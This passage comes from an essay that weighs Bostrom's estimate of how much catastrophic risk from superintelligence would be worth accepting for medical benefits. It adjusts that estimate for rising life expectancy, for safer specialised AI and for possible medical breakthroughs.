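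Bostrom's simplest model also leaves future progress out of its 40-year baseline. The UN expects world life expectancy to rise from 73.3 years in 2024 to 77.4 in 2054, according to the International Longevity Alliance's *Global life expectancy is rising once again* (2024). If ordinary progress gave the average living person two more years, the baseline would be 42. The tolerable risk would then fall from 33% to 30% for a life expectancy of 60, and from 7% to 2% for a life expectancy of 43. Ordinary progress is not guaranteed, though. WHO's *World health statistics 2026* (2026) reports that global gains in life expectancy have still not fully recovered from the COVID pandemic.

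The forecaster should also subtract whatever safer AI could achieve. A program that designs drugs or predicts protein structures may speed up medicine without being able to take control of anything. One of the pauses Gan considers would stop work on stronger models but let customers, who could include medical researchers, keep using existing ones.

Suppose safer AI could deliver the same medicine as superintelligence, but ten years later. At Bostrom's death rate, 22% of people would die during those ten years. The tolerable risk would then fall from 97% to about 21% for a life expectancy of 1,400 years, and from 33% to 7% for one of 60 years. At the world's actual death rate, about 7% of people would die while waiting, so even the end of ageing would justify a risk of only about 7%. Having this safer alternative lowers Bostrom's 97% more than anything else considered here.

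Bostrom accepts the principle and writes that a medical breakthrough, from specialised AI or from research without AI, could push back the best date to launch superintelligence considerably. If people became confident that a treatment would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, they might prefer to wait 50 years for safer superintelligence. They would face the usual risk of death for the first five years and about a tenth of it for the other 45, so the whole wait would be about as deadly as 9.5 years are now. But the case for waiting depends heavily on how likely such a breakthrough is, which he doesn't estimate.

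Someone who thinks safer AI would fall far short should subtract less. Barnett and colleagues at Mechanize, for example, believe that radical life extension needs a much larger economy, which only general AI could build quickly. Specialised AI can also be dangerous, and Bostrom warns that it could help people make new bioweapons. Superintelligence might bring benefits outside medicine too, including protection from other catastrophes. A full decision about AI should include those benefits, but someone who relies on them is no longer arguing from lives saved by medicine.
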